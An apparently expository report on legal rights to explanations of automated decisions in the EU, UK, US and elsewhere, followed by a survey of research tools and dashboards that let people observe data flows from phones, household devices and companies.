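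The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. SCHUFA's new score does not measure income, so a lender that relied on it alone would probably break this rule. The man with €300,000 and a score of 695 could ask his bank how much weight it gave his money.

### Platform work

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Platform Work Directive gives them a right to an explanation when an automated system takes or supports a decision that significantly affects them. A platform that suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, must give written reasons by the day its decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform then has two weeks to reply.

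The Amsterdam case about closed Uber accounts depended on whether employees had really reviewed the drivers' files. Under the directive, Uber would have to give drivers reasons even if employees had reviewed the files. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, so a system could not lawfully block drivers on its own, even for an hour.

Most drivers cannot use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only the first three, but *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) also lists Lithuania. About half of the others were debating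 laws. Germany had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), and CMS's *From gig to guarantee* describes Hungary as having taken no steps.

A directive binds states, and people generally have no claim under it against a private company until national law gives them one. A driver in Berlin or Amsterdam therefore still depends mainly on the GDPR. The European Commission has urged the states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026), and it can take those that don't to the Court of Justice.

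### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including systems for credit scoring, hiring and managing workers. The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed system and the decision significantly affects someone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* requires an effect that people "consider to have an adverse impact" on their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant therefore does not first have to prove that a refusal harmed her.

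Lena would learn less about the software under Article 86 than under the GDPR. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that Article 86 covers the part the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but not how the system produced its output. Lena's lender could write that a low score led an employee to examine her file and that the employee refused her because of three recently opened accounts. It would not have to explain why the software gave her 422 points.

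#### Does it apply yet?

The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the separate omnibus on the AI Act had postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amending text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but leaves Article 86, the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, unchanged. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* concludes that this right has been in force since August 2026.

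In practice, the right may still not apply until the later date, because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections.

The amended Article 111(2) is a further obstacle, because it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every credit model in use today falls into this group. Read literally, the provision means no lender currently owes anyone an explanation under Article 86, and a lender that keeps its present model unchanged may never owe one. A court could limit the exemption to the duties in Chapter III, since the exemption takes its date from that chapter, but the wording covers the whole Act. It therefore seems safer to assume the later date.

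Critics warned of this while the omnibus was still under negotiation. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies now had an incentive to bring their riskiest systems to market early. Systems intended for use by public authorities are exempt only temporarily and must comply by 2 August 2030.

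#### Missing information and missing authorities

Even a lender that wants to explain a decision may not know enough about its software to do so. Article 86 places the duty on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought it from someone else. Article 13 requires the seller to make the system transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes standard documents for passing on this information. Article 13 does not apply until December 2027 either.

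The duty to keep logs starts on the same day. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the Act prescribes no minimum content for the logs of a credit scoring system. Companies must generally keep logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years, although banks follow their own record-keeping rules. An applicant who complains after a year may therefore find a detailed description of the system but no record of how it handled her application.

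People may also not know that an AI system was involved in a decision about them. Article 26(11) will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty as subject to a grace period. It may also be unclear which authority people should complain to. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having notified their contact points without reservation, and three more countries whose designations were not yet final. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) predicted that the appointment of authorities would take months or years more.

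### One refused loan under three laws

Suppose Lena applied for a loan of €8,000 in December 2026, and the lender used both its own formula and a score from a credit agency. Her rights depend on who made the decision.

| What Lena wants | Software refused her | An employee studied the file and refused her |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of her data, from the lender and the agency | Yes, GDPR | Yes, GDPR |
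| An explanation from the lender | Yes, Consumer Credit Directive and GDPR | Yes, Consumer Credit Directive |
| An explanation of the agency's score from the agency | Yes, if the lender drew strongly on the score | Probably not, unless the lender nearly always follows the score |
| The role of the AI system, under the AI Act | Uncertain until December 2027 | Uncertain until December 2027 |

In the first case, the lender could satisfy both laws with one letter. The letter would have to explain the logic, risks and effects of the processing, as the Consumer Credit Directive requires, and the procedure actually applied to Lena's data, as the GDPR requires. If Lena is unhappy with the answer, she may have to choose between complaining to a data protection authority, a financial authority or both.

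In the second case, the lender has to explain its assessment but may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency may not have to tell Lena.

Górski thinks the last row of the table should be empty, because Article 86(3) applies the AI Act's right only where EU law does not already provide it. In his view, the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces Article 86 in credit scoring. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* treats credit as clearly within Article 86, but states that it does not analyse the effect of Article 86(3) on the GDPR. Górski has the better argument for Lena's loan, since the directive already gives her nearly everything that Article 86 would.

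His conclusion does not hold for all credit scoring. The directive protects consumers, so a self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van could not use it. Neither could Marta, because her €10 phone contract was not a loan. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk partly because scores determine who gets housing, electricity and telecommunications. If an employee had refused Marta after looking at her score, her only right to an explanation might come from Article 86.

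### The United Kingdom and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, allow these decisions subject to safeguards, where the previous rules generally banned them. A British lender can now let software refuse applicants without getting their explicit consent or showing that the automated decision is necessary for a contract. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data.

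The lender's duties still apply only to a narrow class of decisions, those that are significant and had "no meaningful human involvement". In judging whether human involvement was meaningful, the lender must consider how far profiling determined the result, and a minister can specify by regulation what counts. For decisions that meet this test, the lender must give the applicant information about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The right to information about the logic involved also remains, but British courts do not have to follow the Court of Justice's 2025 interpretation of it.

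California's rules describe the human reviewer's role in more detail. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use "automated decisionmaking technology" for significant decisions must notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the technology processed their information and how the output affected the decision. The rules cover the technology only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

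Uber's risk team would have had trouble meeting this definition, judging by the evidence it gave in Amsterdam. A bank could meet it by training its loan officers properly and giving them enough time, and would then owe no explanation under these rules. The rules matter less for loans because California's privacy law exempts much of the data covered by federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws. They are likely to benefit job applicants and workers more.

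### Fifty years of reasons for refused credit

Federal law fills much of this gap for American borrowers. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and in 1976 added a duty to give reasons. It wanted to make discrimination harder to hide and to let people find out what was wrong with their applications. The duty applies whether a loan officer or software refuses the application.

A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Reasons such as "you did not meet our internal standards" or "your score was too low" are too vague. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, disclose the score and the main factors behind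 it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. Applicants can sue for violations of the 1974 Act, and several federal agencies enforce it.

#### How specific are the reasons?

The official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule, lets lenders give very brief reasons. They need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also states that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lena might receive a letter that lists "length of residence", "recently opened accounts" and "income", without indicating which mattered most or how much would have been enough.

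The lender also has some choice about which reasons to list. Under the commentary, it can compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed, among other methods. These two comparisons give different results for Lena. Compared with the average applicant, she lost the most points for her address and accounts and the fewest for her income. But suppose the applicants who only just passed had on average lived at their address for 3 years, opened 3 accounts and earned €2,700, which gives 456 points. Compared with them, Lena lost 24 points for income, 10 for her address and none for her accounts, so income would be listed first and her accounts would not be listed.

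The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, tried to make the notices more precise. In 2022 it stated that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they used complex algorithms. In 2023 it added that they could not just tick the closest reason on the government's sample form if it was not the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would have to say more than "purchasing history".

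This advice is technically difficult to follow. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that some credit card lenders used models with more than 1,000 variables. It also reported that its examiners had directed lenders to test their methods for choosing the stated reasons. A 2022 study by the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers found that the available tools differed in how well they identified the reasons for a refusal.

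Public data on refused mortgages are no more detailed. Lenders have to report their reasons to the government using nine categories, such as "credit history", "debt-to-income ratio" and "other". Researchers can count how often lenders use each category, but an applicant refused because of her "credit history" can't learn from these data what in it was the problem.

#### Do people use them?

There is much less evidence on this question. A notice is supposed to prompt the applicant to check her credit report. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, researchers helped 1,001 people go through their reports. About a quarter found at least one error that might matter, and about one in five got a report changed after disputing it. For roughly 5 percent, the correction raised their score enough to put them in a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

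These people had an expert's help. The study did not measure how many refused applicants read the notice, order their report and dispute an error on their own. It supports using the notice to lead people to mistakes in their files, but provides no evidence that the stated reasons help someone whose file is correct.

#### Recent changes

The notices were also meant to expose discrimination, but the government has made them less useful for that purpose. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing such claims from Regulation B. The proposal would leave the duty to give reasons unchanged.

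Suppose a lender marks people down for short residence, which affects immigrants much more than others. A refused immigrant would get a letter giving "length of residence" as the reason. Without a disparate impact claim under the regulation, she would have to show that the lender treated her differently because of her origin, and the letter would be little help with that.

### Convention 108 and other national laws

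Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, opened for signature in 1981, and countries outside Europe can also join. A 2018 protocol modernised it and added one of the broadest explanation rights. Article 9 lets people learn, on request, the "reasoning underlying data processing" when someone applies the results to them. This right applies even if the decision was neither automated nor significant.

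The protocol's explanatory report gives the example of credit scoring, where applicants should learn the logic behind a yes or no and not just the answer. In most countries, a person cannot sue a bank under the treaty alone, because the state has to put it into national law first. The protocol needed 38 ratifications to take effect and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

| Law outside the EU | What triggers the duty | Does a real human decision remove it? | What the organisation must explain | When | Who enforces it |
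|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Information about the decision | After the decision | The UK data protection regulator and courts |
| California's rules | Technology that replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Yes | The logic, the output and how the business used it | On request, within 45 days or 90 with an extension | California's privacy agency and attorney general |
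| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action | No | The specific principal reasons | Normally within 30 days, or on request | Federal agencies and courts |
| Modernised Convention 108, Article 9 | Applying the results of data processing to a person | No | The reasoning behind the processing | On request | National authorities, once national law provides the right |
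| Brazil, Article 20 of the data protection law | A decision based solely on automated processing that affects a person's interests | Yes | The criteria and procedures | On request | The data protection authority |
| Quebec, section 12.1 of the private sector privacy act | A decision based exclusively on automated processing | Yes | The data used, the reasons and the main factors | Notice by the time of the decision, details on request | The privacy commission |
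| China, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law | An automated decision with a major influence on a person's rights | Unclear | The law does not specify | On request | The internet regulator and other authorities |

Quebec's law expressly requires the reasons that led to the decision, so it avoids the European argument about general and individual explanations. It also has no threshold of significance, so a shop whose software refuses a customer a refund would have to explain the refusal. In Brazil, a company may withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority can then audit its system for discrimination. China's law lets people refuse decisions made "solely" by automated means, but its right to an explanation omits that word and may therefore also cover partly automated decisions.

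### How wide should the trigger be?

A narrow trigger saves companies work that may help nobody. If a landlord's assistant glances at a credit score among twenty documents and rejects a tenant because of a bad reference, explaining the score would not explain the rejection. Explaining every decision involving software would also take time away from explaining the decisions the software actually made. California's privacy agency accepted part of this argument. An earlier draft of its rules covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions, but the final version covers only technology that replaces them.

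A broad duty need not involve this much work, however. If the score made no difference, the landlord can write one sentence saying that the reference was the problem. Only organisations that relied on a score have to find out how it was produced. American lenders have given reasons for refusals by humans and machines for half a century, which shows that a broad duty is workable. But their duty is easy to meet partly because Regulation B accepts a reason as short as "length of residence".

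The argument against a narrow rule is that companies will arrange their decisions to avoid it. SCHUFA said the banks made the decisions, and Uber said its risk team did. Neither case proves that the company organised its work to avoid the law, but both show how much time people can lose arguing about whether the rule applies before anyone discusses the reasons for a decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that many risks of discrimination are similar whether software decides alone or advises a human, so a rule that covers only the first case excludes people who may need an explanation just as much.

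The best figures on this problem come from a New York City law on automated hiring tools. Since 2023, employers there have had to publish an audit of any such tool that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test. In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 of them. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the researchers could not tell from outside which employers were breaking the law and which were not covered by it.

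A regulator would face the same difficulty with a lender that claims its employees make all the decisions. The regulator would have to study the employees' work to find out whether the lender owed anyone an explanation. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the regulator can read the explanation without doing this first.

Lawmakers can limit the burden of a broad trigger for explanation rights by requiring less in minor cases, as the Platform Work Directive does. A driver who loses their account gets written reasons without having to ask. A driver who wants to know why a ride went to someone else has to request an explanation, which the platform may give orally.

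## Watching data leave a phone or household device

Under all the laws described so far, Marta depends on an organisation's answer. She can also learn some things by watching her own devices. Phone makers and researchers have built tools for this that work at four points: the phone's operating system, the memory of its apps, its internet connection and the home network. None of these tools can follow data beyond the server that receives it.

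### Five events from one app

Suppose Marta installs a free weather app and logs what it does for a day. The invented log below combines records from several tools, because no ordinary phone keeps all these records in one place.

| Event | Time | Permission used | Destination | Bytes sent | What Marta can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:00:02 | Location | None | 0 | The app read her location when she opened it |
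| 2 | 08:00:03 | None | Weather service | 640 | The app probably asked for a forecast |
| 3 | 08:00:04 | None | Advertising network | 2,100 | An advertising company received something from her phone |
| 4 | 13:30:10 | Contacts | None | 0 | The app read her address book |
| 5 | 02:15:40 | None | Analytics company | 48,000 | The app sent a much larger message while she was asleep |

Event 2 probably contained her location, since a forecast needs one, either as exact coordinates or just as the name of her city. The advertising network may have received her location too. A pair of coordinates takes up about 30 characters, so it would easily fit into the 2,100-byte message. But the message could also have contained her phone's model, language and screen size.

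Event 5 looks more worrying. A message of 48,000 bytes could hold several hundred names and phone numbers, and the app had read her contacts that afternoon. It could also be a crash report or a list of the buttons she pressed. The delay of nearly thirteen hours doesn't show which it was, because some analytics software stores data to send later. Apple's developer guide *Inspecting app activity data* advises testing apps for long enough to catch such delayed connections.

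Even if Marta could read every message, her log would not show what the advertising network did with her data. If event 3 contained her coordinates, the network might have used them to pick an advertisement for a local shop, added them to a record of where she lives and works, or sold them the next day. It might also have inferred from a month of such messages that she had changed jobs.

The log would still help her write a better access request. The app's privacy notice may mention only "advertising partners", but she could now ask a particular company about a message it received at 08:00:04. The company may know her only by her phone's advertising identifier, so she would probably have to include that in the request.

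### The phone's own log

An app has to go through the operating system to read the phone's location or use its camera, so the system can record each access. Android's Privacy Dashboard, introduced in 2021, lists which apps accessed the location, camera and similar data or features, and when. It would show Marta events 1 and 4, but not where the app sent data.

A list of every access can be too long to read. *Privacy Dashboard* (Wu, Chung and colleagues, 2021), a published design for such a display, suggests merging repeated accesses. If an app reads the location ten times within a minute, or in each of ten consecutive minutes, the display could show a single entry that the user can expand. Merging shortens the list, but it makes an app that checks the user's location constantly look much like one that checks it occasionally.

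Apple's version, the App Privacy Report, also covers internet connections. According to Apple's *About App Privacy Report*, it lists which apps used data and sensors over the past seven days, and which domains the apps and the websites opened inside them contacted. The phone encrypts the report and stores it only on the device. Users have to turn it on first, so Marta couldn't use it to investigate something that happened last week. It also leaves out private browsing sessions.

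Users can export the report as a file with more detail. For each domain, the file lists the app, the number of contacts in seven days, and the times of the first and latest contacts. It also marks domains that Apple has identified as potentially collecting information across apps and websites. If the weather app contacted the advertising network 40 times in a week, Marta would see the total but only the times of the first and latest contacts, so she usually couldn't match a contact to a particular reading of her location. The file also doesn't record how much data the app sent or what the data contained.

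The file labels connections as started by either the app or the user, for example when the user taps a link. Developers can change this label for some requests, although Apple tells them to do so only for connections that the user directly controls. A careless or dishonest developer could therefore make a connection look like Marta's own choice.

### Following marked data through the phone

To find out whether event 5 contained Marta's contacts, a tool would have to follow them from the address book to the outgoing message. TaintDroid, a modified version of Android first presented in 2010, did this by marking sensitive data. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *TaintDroid*, describe the process:

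1. When an app reads the contacts, the system attaches a mark for "contacts" to them. It has room for 32 kinds of mark.
2. When the app copies the data or combines them with other data, the result inherits the marks. A text containing a phone number and a location would carry both.
3. The marks stay with the data when the app saves them in a file or passes them to another app.
4. When the app sends marked data to the internet, the system records the marks, the app and the destination.

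If TaintDroid reported a "contacts" mark on event 5, Marta would know that the message contained her contacts or something derived from them. TaintDroid doesn't have to recognise the data in the outgoing message, so changing their format does not hide them.

In 2010, Enck and colleagues tested 30 apps drawn at random from 358 popular free apps that had access to the internet and to the phone's location, camera or microphone. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers without asking for consent. Only two of those 15 displayed terms of use at first launch, and neither set of terms mentioned sending the location. Four sent the location in a binary format, which a search for readable coordinates would have missed.

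The researchers retested the same apps in 2012. Seven of the 15 had disappeared from the app store, and three of the remaining eight still sent location data to such servers. The other five had stopped or did not send it during the test. Smartphones have changed so much since then that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

A determined developer could get around the marks. Suppose an app checks whether Marta is in Vienna and, if she is, writes the number 1 into a new message. The number reveals her city, but it carries no mark because the app did not copy it from the location data. Enck and colleagues consider this trick a sign of malicious intent and suggest looking for it in the app's code.

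TaintDroid slowed the phone by up to 32 percent in a test of pure computation, but people would hardly have noticed this in daily use, since opening an app took 91 milliseconds instead of 79. The greater obstacle was that users had to replace their phone's operating system, which few people would do to see what data a weather app was sending.

### Intercepting traffic from the phone

Razaghpanah, Vallina-Rodriguez and colleagues built Lumen, originally called Haystack, as an ordinary Android app that anyone could install (*Haystack*, 2015). It used the phone's VPN function, which normally sends all traffic through another company's server. Lumen instead received the traffic on the phone itself, inspected a copy and passed the original on to its destination. It could also identify which app had sent each message.

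Encryption is a much bigger problem for this method than for TaintDroid, because messages are already encrypted when Lumen receives them. With the user's permission, Lumen placed itself in the middle of the connection, where it decrypted each message, looked for personal data and encrypted the message again for the real server. The user first had to install a certificate that made the phone trust Lumen.

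Some apps accepted only their own server's certificate and refused the connection. Lumen then let their traffic through unread for five minutes before trying again. Since Android 7, released in 2016, apps by default no longer trust certificates that users install, so Lumen's method would read far fewer messages on a current phone. For the other messages, Marta would see the destination and the amount of data but not the content.

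Lumen increased power use by about 3 percent when the phone was idle with its screen on, and by 9 percent during a YouTube video. Decrypting traffic cut the maximum download speed by roughly a quarter but left enough for high-definition video. It also created a security risk, since anyone who obtained the key behind the certificate could read the user's encrypted traffic. The developers therefore gave each installation its own key.

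The data Lumen's users contributed were most useful when combined. In *Apps, Trackers, Privacy, and Regulators* (2018), Razaghpanah, Nithyanand and colleagues analysed traffic from 14,599 apps on the phones of more than 11,000 people. They found 2,121 advertising and tracking services, 233 of which were missing from popular blocklists. Services belonging to Alphabet, Google's parent company, appeared in over 73 percent of the apps.

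The traffic did not show what happened to the data afterwards, so the researchers turned to privacy policies. Eight of the ten largest advertising and tracking organisations reserved the right to sell data to other organisations or share it with them, and all ten could share it with subsidiaries. Neither the policies nor the traffic could show whether a company had actually sold a particular person's location.

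#### Sending the traffic through a server

*ReCon* (Ren, Rao and colleagues, 2015) did much of the same work outside the phone, by sending users' traffic through a server that searched it for names, locations, passwords and other personal data. This also worked on iPhones and required no changes to the operating system. On a web page, users could see what ReCon had found, mark it as right or wrong, and block or replace data they did not want to send.

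The server could detect personal data without being given a user's name or email address in advance. The researchers trained it on more than 72,000 messages from test phones, in which they knew where the personal data were, and it learned which surrounding words indicated them. In messages to one domain, for example, the word "email" alone was not enough to indicate an email address, but a request to a "user" page without two other terms usually contained one.

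In a study with 92 users, ReCon examined about 1.1 million data flows and found personal data in 9,573. Users confirmed 5,351 of these findings and rejected 39. They didn't rate the rest, which were mostly device identifiers, probably because few people know their phone's serial numbers. The low number of rejections is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much ReCon missed.

The most serious finding was that 21 apps sent login details without encryption, so someone on the same open wireless network could have read them. The apps included the dating app Match.com and Epocrates, an app for doctors. Both companies fixed the problem after the researchers reported it, which also protected people who did not use ReCon.

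To protect the participants, ReCon did not decrypt traffic in this study. The same approach would find far less today because most apps now encrypt their traffic. Users also had to trust the server's operator with their unencrypted traffic and a list of every service their phone contacted, which is a considerable drawback for anyone worried about who collects their data.

### Televisions and other devices at home

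People can't install a monitoring app on most televisions, speakers or light bulbs, but these devices all send their data through the home router. IoT Inspector, a free program for home computers, monitors this traffic by placing the computer between a device and the router (Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues, *IoT Inspector*, 2019). Every two seconds, the program sends each of them a message that falsely identifies the computer as the other. The device then sends its traffic to the computer, which records details about it and forwards it to the router.

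IoT Inspector shows a table of the companies each device contacts, with their countries and the amount of data, and a chart of the traffic over time. For a Samsung television in the researchers' lab, the table included Netflix, Facebook and the advertising service DoubleClick. The tool doesn't collect the content of messages, even unencrypted ones. It identifies many companies from the domain names visible when a device sets up a connection, but newer forms of encryption can hide those names. Routing traffic through the computer also slows the connection slightly.

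Volunteers used the program on 984 televisions and streaming sticks in April and May 2019. Of these, 404 contacted at least one known advertising or tracking service, and the researchers counted 350 advertising and tracking domains. The true number of devices was probably higher, because half of the active users collected no more than about 35 minutes of traffic. Recordings that short would often miss a television that contacted an advertiser only once a day. Televisions sold since 2019 may behave differently.

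Even the researchers could only guess why devices made some of these connections. Several Samsung domains were common on televisions and almost absent from computers. Huang and colleagues speculated that the televisions used them to send information about the picture on the screen, report viewing habits or fetch advertisements. Some sets identify programmes from samples of the picture, a technique called automatic content recognition. A viewer who sees only that her television sent 600 kilobytes to such a domain can't tell whether it reported the film she was watching.

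A user may also be unable to stop the data from leaving. A common way to block a company is to prevent the home router from looking up the company's internet address, but many devices do the lookup elsewhere. Google's smart speakers looked up 243 of 244 addresses through Google's own service instead of the lookup service the home network had assigned. In the lab, blocking advertising domains also stopped some television apps from loading.

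### AI assistants that read the screen or browse

With AI assistants, a record of connections shows even less about what was sent. Suppose Marta lets an assistant read her screen and asks it to explain a letter from her doctor. Apple's exported file has a category for screen recording, so it could show that an app had captured the screen, and the list of domains might include the assistant's provider. These entries would look the same if she had asked about a weather map, so she couldn't tell from them that medical information had left her phone.

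TaintDroid's approach would probably help less with an assistant that reads screenshots than with a simple app. A screenshot can contain a name, a diagnosis and a bank balance, and the assistant's answer may draw on any of them. If everything derived from the screenshot inherits its marks, nearly every message to the provider would trigger the same warning.

An assistant that acts in a browser can also be hard to monitor, because the browser may run on the provider's computers. If Marta asks the assistant to compare phone contracts, it could visit ten operators' websites and type her address into their forms without the traffic passing through her phone or router. She would see only her connection to the provider. If the browser runs on her own device, the operators' domains may appear in a log, but it could be hard to tell the assistant's visits from hers. Apple's system already attributes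 connections from a web browser inside an app to the user.

### Does seeing data flows change behaviour?

*Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people change their settings when they learn how often apps use their data. The field study followed 23 Android users for 22 days in 2014. In the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. In the second, they gave participants AppOps, a settings screen for refusing individual permissions. In the final eight days, they also sent participants one message a day about how often apps had accessed their location, contacts, calendar or call logs.

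The settings screen alone had a strong effect. In the second week, 15 people withdrew 272 permissions, including some from preinstalled apps they never used, but they soon lost interest in the screen. After the messages began, 16 people withdrew another 122 permissions, 95 of them in direct response to a message. One participant, shocked by a count of more than 4,000, said, "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone."

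The study had no comparison group that kept the settings screen without getting messages, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. But use of the screen was already falling, which makes it likely that the messages caused most of the new activity. In Ren and colleagues' study, 20 of the 26 people who answered a survey said they found ReCon useful and had changed their habits. This is weaker evidence because the other users did not answer, and nobody checked what the 20 had changed.

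#### Alarm fatigue

People may stop paying attention to a warning they see every day. Almuhimedi and colleagues sent 125 messages, and participants opened their settings after 53 of them and ignored 41. They were less likely to open the settings when a second message about the same kind of data arrived four days later. Some messages also came at bad times, including one that covered a participant's running app during a run.

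Someone who has already refused an app access to her location has little reason to return to the settings four days later, so the weaker response does not necessarily mean that people were tired of the warnings. Eight days are too short to show whether the messages would still work after months, and the researchers left that question open. They suggest leaving out apps that the user has already accepted and letting her choose when to receive messages.

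#### Misreading the display

The messages counted how often apps accessed data on the phone, not how often they sent those data to a company, which is what a user might understand by "shared". A weather app that updates its display every few minutes could top the list without sending anything to an advertiser, while an app that reads the location once and sells it would be near the bottom. Participants said the large numbers were what caught their attention, so the counts can make them angry at the wrong app.

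Also showing where the data goes could correct this mistake, but many people find the destinations hard to understand. For *Transparency or Information Overload?*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 American iPhone users in late 2023 while they looked through their own App Privacy Reports. The participants easily understood which apps had used their camera or location, and knew how to withdraw a permission. All of them also noticed that several apps or websites had contacted the same domain.

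But almost all were confused about some part of the network activity. They were unsure what an app does when it "contacts" a domain, why the lists were so long, and whether they should worry. Some wanted to block particular domains, which the iPhone did not allow, or to delete an app they were unwilling to give up. A few could not think of anything to do. The sample is small, but a larger group would probably have the same problems with the display.

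A long list of domains can also frighten people needlessly. An app that contacts twenty domains may be loading pictures and videos, while an app that contacts only one may be sending it a precise location. Wu and colleagues recommend explaining why an app contacts a domain and grouping the technical details. A useful message for Marta might be "Your weather app read your contacts today. It can show forecasts without them." She could check this by denying the app access to her contacts and seeing whether it still shows forecasts.

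Explaining the purpose of a connection is harder. The phone can record that the app contacted an analytics company at 02:15, but only the developer and the company know why. A display that repeated the developer's explanation would have the same weakness as privacy labels, which Koch and colleagues found to be incomplete for many iPhone apps. The phone maker could at least compare the stated purpose with the permissions and times in its log and flag any mismatch.

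### Other people in the household

A tool that shows Marta what her devices send can also show her what other people do at home. If she monitors a smart plug connected to her flatmate's bedside lamp, she can see when the lamp goes on and off, and so roughly when her flatmate sleeps or is out. She can work this out from the timing of the plug's traffic, without reading its content.

IoT Inspector reduces the risk by monitoring only devices that the user selects and by not uploading traffic from apparent phones, tablets or computers. Because the program may mistake a television for a computer, the user can override the block by entering the device's hardware address, often printed on the device. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced user could find a phone's address over the network and bypass the protection, though such a user could probably monitor the phone without their program.

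The program also sent data to the researchers' server. It replaced hardware addresses with codes and did not upload the content of messages, but a device name such as "Joe's TV" could still identify someone. Users could delete a device's data afterwards, but a flatmate who had never seen the program would not have known there was data to delete.

Marta's flatmate may also have little legal protection against her, since the GDPR does not cover purely private uses of personal data. An operating system's log causes fewer such problems because it covers one phone and stays on it, although a partner who knows the passcode can read it. On a shared network, Marta should ask the others before she starts monitoring, limit it to devices such as the television, and delete the records once she has her answer.

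## Live records supplied by the company itself

Marta's phone can show that her weather app contacted an advertising network, but not what the network then did with her data. An access request would give her a copy of the data the network held about her on one day. To follow her data while companies use it, she would need a running record from their computers. Researchers have designed several such records, and Estonia runs one that covers look-ups by officials. EU law also requires live access to data from connected products and the largest platforms, but this access doesn't show what a company does with the data.

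### Who keeps the record

In the late 2000s Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch legal philosopher, argued that hiding one's data gives little protection against profiling, because a company can apply a profile built from other people's data to someone who has disclosed almost nothing. Hildebrandt called for "transparency-enhancing tools" that would let people foresee how profiles might affect them. Some would get the information from the company. Others would do "counter-profiling", observing how a company treats people and inferring its profiles. If an online shop quoted Marta higher prices whenever she used a new phone, counter-profiling could reveal the pattern, but she would have to guess the reason.

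Hildebrandt's proposal was a concept, with no fixed record format or login to test. Later projects were more concrete. Karlstad University in Sweden developed the Data Track in a series of EU-funded projects. *Transparency dashboard and control panel release V1* (Raschke, Drozd and Bos, 2018) presents a dashboard from SPECIAL, another EU-funded project. *The Privacy API* (Bonné, Quax and Lamotte) proposes an interface that would let people query the data a company makes available to data brokers. British universities built Databox, a small computer that keeps a household's data at home. Estonia's data tracker is a public service.

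| Tool | Who records an event | What the record holds | How the user gets in | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Track | The user's own device, plus the company if it cooperates | Data disclosed, recipient and agreed terms | Her own device, and a login or pseudonym for the company's records | Many people confused their own records with the company's |
| SPECIAL dashboard | The company | Type of data, purpose, time, recipients and storage location | No login in the tests, which used invented data | Most people could not find the purposes of one type of data |
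| Privacy API | The company | Data and inferences available to brokers | Login with the company | Untested proposal |
| Databox | The box at home | Each program's use of the data and what it sends out | Her own box | Working prototypes, no wide use |
| Estonia's tracker | The public body that holds the data | Institution, time and purpose of a look-up | National electronic identity | In everyday use, but with gaps in coverage |

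The Data Track's main screen showed the user in the middle, her data above and the companies below. If she clicked on a company, lines connected it to the data she had given it. She could also open a cooperating company's own records and ask for corrections. A user who confuses the company's records with those on her own computer may believe that deleting an entry on her computer also deletes it at the company.

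#### The SPECIAL dashboard

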